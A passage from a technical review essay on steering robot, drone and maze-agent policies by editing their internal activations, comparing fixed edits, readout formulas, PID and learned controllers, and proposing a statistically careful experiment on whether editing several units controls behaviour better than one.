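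Tests on a real arm suggest that the edits may need to change while the agent is acting. Holding six "low" neurons at 10 gave the lowest paths, and holding six "slow" neurons at 10 gave the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" edits had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. Editing six random neurons also had little effect, which is some evidence that the words identify useful neurons.

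At each step of the speed test, the team calculated what every edited version would do, then carried out the unedited model's action. The comparison is fair because every version faces the same situation, but it can't measure how an edit's effects build up over a task.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, later applied this kind of edit throughout whole simulated tasks in a newer robot model. The arm stayed within a 10 cm lifting limit in about 74% of runs, but it never met a requirement to lift the object at least 20 cm. The real arm showed the same one-sided pattern.

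### Recalculating the edit at every step

Adding a constant can fail even when it pushes in the right direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues train a linear readout, a weighted sum of activations that estimates some quantity, such as how far the arm is about to move upwards. Suppose the readings in three situations are 2, 5 and 9, and the operator wants them all between 8 and 12. A constant raises all three by the same amount, but the lowest must rise by at least 6 and the highest can rise by at most 3, so no constant works.

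Their edit depends on the current reading instead:

u = (limit − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the readout's list of weights, ‖w‖ is its Euclidean length, and the limit is the end of the wanted range nearer to the reading. If the reading is already in range, the edit is zero. In the example, the three readings would move by 6, 3 and 0. The direction w never changes, so there is still only one independent control, but the formula recalculates the size of the edit at every step. Doing so adds about 1% to the model's computing time.

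In one simulated task, the robot was supposed to grasp a wine bottle by its base. It did so in 28% of runs without an edit, 3% with the constant edit and 73% with the recalculated edit. A real robot that was supposed to pick up a coffee mug by its handle did so in 14%, 38% and 74% of runs, respectively. Recalculating may not account for all of the improvement, because the two edits also differ in direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the recalculated edit's direction to recorded robot behaviour, while the constant edit used neurons chosen by the words associated with them.

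The formula always brings the reading into range, yet the robot still chose the wrong grasp about a quarter of the time. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, analyses this gap between a reading and the thing it is meant to measure. Suppose both start at 0, the target is 1, and an edit moves the true quantity only half as far as the reading. A feedback loop will keep correcting until the reading is 1 and then stop, with the true quantity at 0.5. In a linear system, once the reading has reached its target,

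remaining error = −m − ρ × e

where m is how far the true quantity was above the reading at the start, and e is the error that the reading showed at the start. The response mismatch ρ is −0.5 in this example, because the true quantity responds 50% less than the reading. With m = 0 and e = 1, the remaining error is 0.5.

Erramilli tested the full version of this formula, which also covers loops that have not finished correcting, on small networks with nonlinear later layers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual final errors. The operator therefore can't rely on the feedback loop's own measure of success and has to measure the behaviour separately.

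### One number for ten neurons, or ten numbers

In CTRL-STEER, Babu and colleagues also choose neurons by their words, but they start from six direction words: up, down, left, right, forward and backward. For each word they find the five closest neurons. They discard neurons with unrelated meanings by hand and keep the best ten.

Their simpler controller is a PID controller, which calculates one number at each step and writes it to all ten neurons:

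αₜ = K_P × eₜ + K_I × (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D × (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The error eₜ is the target height or speed minus the current one, and the three K values are fixed settings called gains. The first (proportional) term pushes harder the further the arm is from the target. Used alone, it usually leaves the arm short, because the push weakens as the error shrinks. The second (integral) term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the shortfall is gone. The third (derivative) term reduces the push when the error is already falling, which limits overshooting.

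Babu and colleagues use gains of 4, 0.5 and 1. If the errors so far are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the three terms are 2, 1.15 and −0.3, and the controller sends their sum, 2.85. They limit the output to between 0 and 20.

Nguyen found the same three effects in a loop that runs through a language model's layers instead of over time. The proportional term alone left a lasting error. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

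The PID controller seems badly suited to the microwave task. Its target is twice the arm's starting height, which the unedited arm did not reach in any task. As the arm comes down to the opening, the error grows and the controller pushes upwards harder. If the ten neurons include some for "up" and some for "down", writing the same number to all of them also pushes the arm both up and down.

The second controller avoids both problems in principle. It is a small policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that sets a separate number for each of the ten neurons at every step. Its reward is the arm's current height or speed, plus a bonus for completing the task. It loses the bonus if the arm hits the microwave, so it can learn to ease off before a collision.

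However, this controller's inputs are the ten activations, how much they have just changed, the numbers it sent last time and the fraction of the episode that has passed. It doesn't receive the arm's height or the mug's position, so it has to detect the moment of insertion from the neurons' activity or the time. If it relies mostly on the time, a schedule fixed in advance might work as well, but Babu and colleagues didn't test one.

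### Did the arm move higher or faster?

The main tests used 40 simulated tasks from four LIBERO task sets, with 20 runs of each. The table averages the results over the four sets. One group of edits was meant to raise the arm and the other to speed it up.

| Edit | Success, height edits | Average height (m) | Success, speed edits | Average speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
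| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.791 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.790 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.756 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.791 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.787 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Babu and colleagues emphasise that success rates collapsed under the strongest fixed edit and rose slightly with the learned controller. But neither controller made the arm move noticeably higher or faster on average.

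The paper's explanation is that averages hide the effect because the arm has to come down and slow down to grasp things, so it also reports how far the arm is above a threshold height, added up over the whole run. This total doesn't show the effect either, averaging 96.1 with the learned controller and 96.2 with no edit. A similar measure for speed fell slightly, from 3.01 to 2.95 cm/s.

So the LIBERO results show that the controllers avoided the damage done by a strong edit, as did a fixed edit of 5. They don't show better control of height or speed. The learned controller's higher success rate may have little to do with steering, because it was trained with a reward for completing each task. With 800 runs per method, the 2.5-point gain under height steering could easily be chance, though the 4.8-point gain under speed steering is less likely to be.

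The PID controller's published settings also seem inconsistent with its results. Its target speed was 30 cm/s, about 16 cm/s above the arm's average. If speed was measured in centimetres per second, the proportional term alone would be 64, so the controller would send its maximum of 20 nearly all the time. A fixed edit of 20 almost always made the robot fail, but the PID controller had a success rate of 72.5%. It probably sent much smaller values, perhaps because the code measured speed in metres per second, which would make the proportional term 0.64. Such a weak edit would explain why the robot kept succeeding and why its speed didn't change.

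Even the microwave task doesn't support the claim made about it. In the height-steering tests, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 runs under every condition: each controller, the best fixed strength for that task, and no edit.

Two smaller tests are more encouraging. The first used OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings.

| Edit | Average speed (cm/s) | Success, speed edits | Total above height threshold | Success, height edits |
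|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.0% | 39.2 | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 25.2 | 14.9% | 48.0 | 12.5% |
| PID controller | 18.9 | 45.8% | 47.3 | 46.0% |
| Learned controller | 21.4 | 48.9% | 48.1 | 47.6% |

Here the learned controller made the arm 26% faster, and the robot succeeded more often. For height, it matched the strong fixed edit without the failures. These results are the best evidence for CTRL-STEER, although Babu and colleagues don't give the number of runs or the variation between them.

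In the second test, which used a different robot model, X-VLA, the learned controller raised the total above the threshold from 162 to 400, while the success rate stayed at about 60%. But the arm's average height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 metres, and the height it exceeded 5% of the time also fell. The total grows with the length of a run, so the arm may have spent longer above the threshold without going higher.

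The learned controller usually did better than the PID controller, but that is not evidence that ten independent controls are better than one. The learned controller also had different inputs and, unlike the PID controller, trained on every task and received a reward for success. It would be much fairer to compare it with a learned controller that sent one number to all ten neurons.

### Making a danger seem closer

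An experiment with drones gives clearer evidence that changing an edit during a task can alter behaviour. In *Latent Activation Editing*, eight simulated drones fly to their goals through a room full of obstacles. At every step, a classifier checks 30 activations in each drone's policy for signs of a crash within the next 250 steps. If it detects them three times in a row, the method overwrites the activations for neighbours and obstacles with their predicted values ten steps closer to a crash, which makes the danger seem nearer. When the classifier detects no danger, the method leaves the activations unchanged.

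The edit cut collisions by almost 90% across 2,600 test set-ups and eliminated them in 2,175. But the researchers had chosen these set-ups because the unedited policy crashed in every one, in a simulator with no randomness, so almost any small change to a flight might avoid some of the crashes. That is less likely to explain the whole improvement because the edit still helped when the researchers restored the randomness, and a sparse-autoencoder edit to the same policy left about five times as many collisions.

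The share of drones that reached the goal safely rose only from 58% to 64%. The remaining 583 collisions could have involved at most about 6% of the drones, so roughly 30% neither crashed nor reached the goal.

The timing of the edit affected the number of collisions. There were 1,124 when the classifier predicted only 50 steps ahead, nearly twice as many as when it predicted 250 steps ahead.

The choice of activations mattered far more. When the edit also overwrote the activations for the drone's own motion, there were 12 times as many collisions as with no edit. A likely reason is that a drone can safely turn away from an obstacle that is farther off than it seems, but can become unstable if it corrects a tilt it doesn't have. The edit can spare these activations only because they are separate from the others in this layer. The next layer mixes them with everything else, and editing that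 layer did even more harm.

### Two numbers for every feature

Das and colleagues used the same kind of drone policy but let a learned controller choose the edits. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 30 activations and selected the features that correlated best with the behaviour they wanted to change. At each step, the controller sets a multiplier between 0.5 and 10 and an offset between −0.1 and 0.1 for each of these features. Its inputs include the features' current values, its previous edit and information about the task, such as where the drone's teammates are.

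The table shows results over 1,000 random layouts for two tasks, following a set speed and flying in a square formation. The readout formula is adapted from the one used by Buurmeijer and colleagues.

| Edit | Speed error (m/s) | Flights without collision | Formation error | Flights without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed push | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
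| Readout formula | 0.294 | 99.0% | 0.315 | 95.8% |
| Learned, multiplier only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Learned, offset only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned, both | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

Unlike the arm in the LIBERO tests, the drones clearly changed their behaviour. The full edit cut the speed error by 74% and the formation error by 69%, and it barely increased collisions.

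Recalculating an edit at every step is not enough by itself, since the readout formula does this and still made the formation slightly worse. Where a drone should go depends on where its teammates are, and the formula may have too little information about them because it uses only the drone's own activations. The learned controller receives the teammates' positions directly.

The last two rows give useful evidence about independent controls. Both versions use a learned controller with the same features and reward, but the full version sets twice as many numbers. The extra numbers slightly improved the target behaviour and prevented most of the collisions. Multipliers alone achieved almost nothing, probably because multiplying can't switch on a feature that is at zero. However, the second number edits the same feature in a different way, so this doesn't show that adding more features or neurons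 would help similarly.

More controls can also worsen performance. When Das and colleagues removed the autoencoder and let the controller edit all 30 activations directly, it had 60 numbers to set. With the same amount of training, the formation error rose to 0.797 and a third of the flights had collisions. The controller could also change every activation that describes the drone's own motion, so the number of controls may not be the only problem.

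However, signals that track the agent's own motion can sometimes be edited safely. For the speed task, Das and colleagues picked features that track the drone's velocity, and 98.7% of flights were still free of collisions. Their controller makes limited changes and its training penalises crashes, whereas *Latent Activation Editing* replaces activations outright.

### Training a second policy

All of these methods take little computation to run. CTRL-STEER's learned controller makes each step of the robot model about 12% slower, and *Latent Activation Editing* can run on a small drone's onboard processor. Training them is more demanding. Babu and colleagues train a separate controller for every task, so 40 tasks require 40 controllers for height and another 40 for speed. They don't report how long that takes, or say whether they tested the controllers on arrangements kept out of training.

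Das and colleagues train one controller per behaviour, which all the drones share across many layouts. For the formation task, training the controller used as much simulated flying as retraining the original policy, but the controller flew in formation better and more safely. It could also be hard to train. When they changed the type of probability distribution that the controller draws its edits from, but kept the same limits, every flight had a collision.

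A learned controller is also a second policy, and it can fail in the same ways as the agent's original policy. Its training reward may leave out something the operator cares about, or it may learn a goal that only happens to fit its training environments. The combined system still needs testing, even if the original weights are unchanged.

The camera-avoidance task illustrates this objection. The original drone policy has no information about cameras, so the controller has to decide when and where to avoid them. In one layout with denser camera coverage, it kept the drones completely out of sight, but some stopped before reaching their goals. An operator might not want this trade-off, which depends on the controller's reward.

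Still, steering the drones through the original policy's activations seems to preserve some of its skill. Das and colleagues trained another controller to correct the motor commands directly, with the same inputs, reward and amount of training as the activation controller. In the speed task, this controller reduced the error only to 0.269, and just 0.1% of the drones reached their goals safely, compared with 89.9% under the activation controller.

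The readout formula is easier to check than either learned controller, because an operator can see the direction of the edit and the exact condition that triggers it. But it had little effect on the drones, where the learned controller worked much better. Das and colleagues caution that the learned controller's limits on the size of each edit don't guarantee that the drones will fly safely or stay stable.

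## What experiment would show that several units control better than one?

Nobody seems to have fairly compared edits to one unit of an agent with edits to several. Mini and colleagues compared editing one activation with editing eleven, but the edits were not matched. The closest comparisons come from language models, and their results are mixed.

### Mixed evidence from language models

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, made models carry out tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding to the activations of selected neurons, without showing the models any examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

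| Edit | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 64 neurons, one shared strength | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 64 neurons, separate strengths | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Thousands of neurons, separate strengths | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Setting a separate strength for each neuron appears to help a lot, while using more than 64 neurons appears to help very little. But the search for separate strengths also replaced some of the neurons, so part of the gain may come from a better choice of neurons. The table also has no data on side effects.

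*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found that changing one crosscoder feature raised a tool-use score by 65 percentage points, about as much as changing all seven features of the same kind. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together. With 40 prompts per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 65-point increase runs from 48 to 82 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between one feature and seven. Changing one feature also changes many neurons, so it is not a single-neuron edit.

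Language-model researchers have shared benchmarks for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes several, including AxBench, which has 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction-following. There seems to be no equivalent for edits to agents. Miao and colleagues and Babu and colleagues both used the LIBERO robot tasks, but tried to change different aspects of the robot's behaviour.

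### A proposed study

In a proposed study that nobody has run, researchers would train ten copies of the cheese-seeking maze network, each from different random starting weights. They would then remove the cheese and try to send the mouse to a chosen square within a time limit. Mazes suit this test because software can generate any number of them and success is easy to check.

For each network, the researchers would choose channels and strengths on one group of mazes, with targets in certain regions. They would then freeze those choices and test them in three new settings:

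- new layouts, with targets in the same regions
- new goals, with targets in regions they had not used
- harder dynamics, in which one move in ten goes in a random direction

The code would still write to the position that matches each target, but the channels and strengths would stay the same. A "unit" here is one activation in one channel, as in the original +5.5 edit.

| What the researchers change | What the comparison tests |
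|---|---|
| The best single unit | The standard that larger sets have to beat |
| The best sets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units | Whether more units help, and where the gain levels off |
| Random sets of the same sizes | Whether it matters which units they edit |
| The whole layer, with a steering vector | Whether a small set does better than a broad edit |
| The weights, by fine-tuning | How much retraining could achieve |
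| The input, by drawing cheese at the target | Whether editing the network is necessary |

Drawing cheese at the target is a demanding comparison, since it beat every edit that Mini and colleagues scored. Fine-tuning would require a separate retrained copy of the agent for each target region, because the picture doesn't show where an unmarked target is. New goals would require more retraining, and the researchers should report how much.

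### Matching disruption and tuning effort

Poupart and colleagues provide the best template for a fair comparison, with equal action KL budgets, random vectors and five random seeds for each fit. But in the maze, a budget averaged over all squares would penalise edits for changing the mouse's actions as intended. Suppose the unedited mouse turns right at a fork with probability 0.97, and a successful edit makes it turn left with probability 0.9. The action KL at that square is 2.1. If one square in 20 is such a fork, the average is above 0.1, even if the edit changes nothing elsewhere.

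A better experiment would match the edits on squares where the mouse should keep its current behavior, and repeat the comparison at several budgets. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes this approach with language models, measuring the shift only on neutral sentences. It also warns that edits with equal shifts on those sentences may disrupt the task by different amounts, so the researchers would still have to measure the mouse's competence directly.

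A longer search finds more lucky results. If 128 units all have a true success rate of 75% and a researcher tests each in 40 episodes, the highest score will be about 91% on average. Every kind of edit should therefore get the same number of simulated episodes for choosing units and setting strengths, including the random sets, whose strengths also need tuning. This somewhat disadvantages large sets, which have more combinations to search, so it would be worth repeating the study with ten times as many episodes for tuning.

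### What to measure in the maze

The mouse succeeds if it reaches the target in time. The researchers should separately record how often it takes the correct turn at forks, because an edit can make the mouse head the right way but still bump into walls. They could measure side effects by counting wasted steps and by testing whether the mouse still finds real cheese as well as before when they switch the edit off and on between episodes with different aims.

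An average can hide a type of maze in which the edit nearly always fails, so the researchers should also report the success rate for the worst type. If the true success rate is 80% in each of 20 types and each type gets 25 episodes, chance alone will lower the worst observed rate to about 64% on average. One solution is to use half the episodes to identify the worst type and the other half to estimate its success rate.

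The experiment should also test each edit across a full range of strengths, from no effect to breakdown. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, the best strength recovered 50% of the gain from retraining on one set of robot tasks and 90% on another, so a comparison at a single strength could favour either edit. An edit that works over a wide range of strengths also has an advantage, because its exact setting matters less.

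### Separating units from controls

Comparing one unit with eight separately adjustable units changes two things at once. To separate them, the researchers would fix a set of eight units in each network and edit it in three ways:

- one strength shared by all eight units
- two strengths, each shared by four units
- eight separate strengths

All three cases use the same units, so any difference must come from the number of controls or how well the search sets them. For a fair comparison, the shared strength should multiply each unit's normal range of activation.

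Eight separate strengths can reproduce any single shared strength, so with a thorough search they can't do worse than a shared strength on the mazes used for tuning. They can still do worse on new mazes if the search overfits the tuning mazes, as may have happened with the most detailed chess edits.

Choosing a branch at a fork may also be too easy to show the value of extra controls, because one control is often enough to select either direction. A second task should require changing two quantities separately.

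### A richer environment

ForageWorld, the survival game built by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, would suit the second task. Their trained agents eat about once every 95 steps and drink about three times as often. An operator could try to make an agent drink a quarter more often while eating as much as before, and then try to make it eat more while drinking as much as before. An edit with one control will generally miss at least one of these targets, but an edit with two might meet both. The matching input change would alter the thirst or hunger level that the agent observes, and this may be the simplest method.

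Reward alone would be a poor measure. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues let agents see only what was in front of them, the final reward did not reveal major differences in how the agents behaved. Early in training, their agents also stayed near the starting point for a time. An edit meant to keep an agent away from predators could look successful just because it makes the agent stay near where it started.

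Their measure of how widely an agent roams would reveal this. It is the entropy of the agent's position:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of time the agent spends on a square, and the sum runs over all squares. An agent that never moves scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among 100 squares scores 4.6.

They also used a regression to predict which food patch an agent would return to, based on its history with each patch. Unedited agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. A precise edit for caution should make an agent avoid predators more and leave its other preferences about the same. But an edited agent also visits different places, so the regression coefficients could change even if the agent's preferences haven't.

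ForageWorld agents have memory, so an edit's effects can continue after the operator switches it off. The researchers should keep recording for some time afterwards. *RolloutFaith* (2026) shows that an immediate measurement can be misleading, using networks that predict the next frames of a game. One type of edit improved predictions for a pole-balancing game by only 0.34 percentage points at first, but by an average of 3.24 points over the steps that followed, although the same type of edit did harm in another game.

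### Do two units work better together?

To test whether two units interact, researchers run the agent with neither unit edited, with each edited alone, and with both edited. The success rates below are invented.

| | Unit Q unedited | Unit Q edited |
|---|---|---|
| Unit P unedited | 40% | 55% |
| Unit P edited | 50% | 80% |

Alone, P adds 10 points and Q adds 15, so if their effects simply added up, the pair would reach 65%. It reaches 80%, which makes the interaction

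80 − 50 − 55 + 40 = 15 points

A negative interaction can mean that the edits overlap or interfere, but when success rates are high it may only reflect the 100% limit. Suppose the success rate is 40% with neither edit, 75% with either one alone and 95% with both. The interaction is −15 points, because adding the two gains would give an impossible 110%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit. Adding the effects on that scale predicts 93%, so the pair does slightly better than expected. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates and say which scale they used.

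A positive interaction doesn't prove that the second unit is necessary, since a stronger edit to P alone might also reach 80%. To test this, the researchers would have to compare the pair with the best single-unit edit that has the same action KL. Two units can also be better than one without any interaction, if their effects add up and neither can produce a large enough effect alone.

All four conditions should use the same mazes. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) shows why, though it tested robot policies and changed things like lighting and camera angle instead of neurons. At medium severity, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each change alone but failed under all of them combined in 13.5% of set-ups. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under the combination. The rate of success under every change alone therefore differed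 from the rate under the combination by only 0.25 points, even though the two outcomes differed in more than a quarter of the set-ups.

Some of these switches could be due to chance if a policy picks its actions randomly. Sawada and Kasahara reran their three randomised policies and found that the share of switches stayed about the same, but chance alone would also produce a stable share. A better check is to run the same edit twice in each maze and count how often the outcome differs between the two runs. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the randomised policies, so its result doesn't have this problem.

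### How many episodes?

Suppose the best single unit succeeds 75% of the time and a set of eight succeeds 85% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of independent episodes for each edit is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

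In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives 250. The same ten-point gap is harder to detect when success rates are closer to 50%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a requirement of about 356 episodes for comparing 60% with 70%. Detecting an interaction also takes more data, because the estimate combines four uncertain rates. The invented 15-point interaction would take about 313 episodes in each of the four conditions to detect.

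Episodes that share a maze are not fully independent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of episodes per maze, and ρ is how strongly outcomes in the same maze resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten episodes per maze and ρ = 0.2, the requirement rises from 247 to about 692. If the mouse always takes its most probable action from the same starting square, every run in a maze is identical, so ρ is 1 and ten runs give no more information than one. Since new mazes are very easy to generate, it is best to run one episode per maze.

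Testing both edits in the same mazes can again reduce the number of mazes needed. If the eight-unit edit succeeds where the single-unit edit fails in 15% of mazes, and the reverse happens in 5%, about 155 mazes are enough. The saving disappears if the two edits' failures are unrelated.

Running more episodes can't make up for testing too few networks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about robots handling unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. If the two edits were equally good, all five networks in a five-network test would favour the same edit 6% of the time by chance. The proposal uses ten networks because nine or more would agree by chance only 2% of the time.

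The researchers should also name their main comparison in advance. If they want to draw conclusions from five comparisons, a common precaution is to test each at 1% significance, which raises the required sample size from 247 to about 368. They shouldn't add episodes because the first results look promising. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) explains that doing so invalidates an ordinary test, and offers a test that allows researchers to check results as they arrive. Such a test matters most with real robots, where each trial takes human effort. Scoring partial progress can also reduce the number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports needing up to 70% fewer than standard methods.

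### What would each result mean?

The table assumes that the edits have equal action KL and that the results come from the new mazes.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The best single unit comes within five points of every larger set | One unit is enough for this task |
| Eight units with one shared strength beat the best single unit | Editing more units helps, even with one control |
| Eight separate strengths beat one shared strength | More independent controls help |
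| Random sets do as well as chosen sets | The method of choosing units adds nothing |
| Drawing cheese or fine-tuning works better with no more disruption | Neither kind of activation edit is the best tool |

Showing that one unit controls as well as several takes the most data, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. It takes about 1,100 episodes per edit to show that two edits with success rates near 80% are within five points of each other, over four times as many as it takes to detect a ten-point gap.

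The three test settings could also disagree. If eight units control the agent better than one on new layouts but worse when moves sometimes go wrong, the larger set probably relies on something specific to the mazes used for tuning, and an operator who expects conditions to change would be safer with the single unit. If the larger set does better on average but worse in the worst type of maze, the choice depends on how serious a failure would be.
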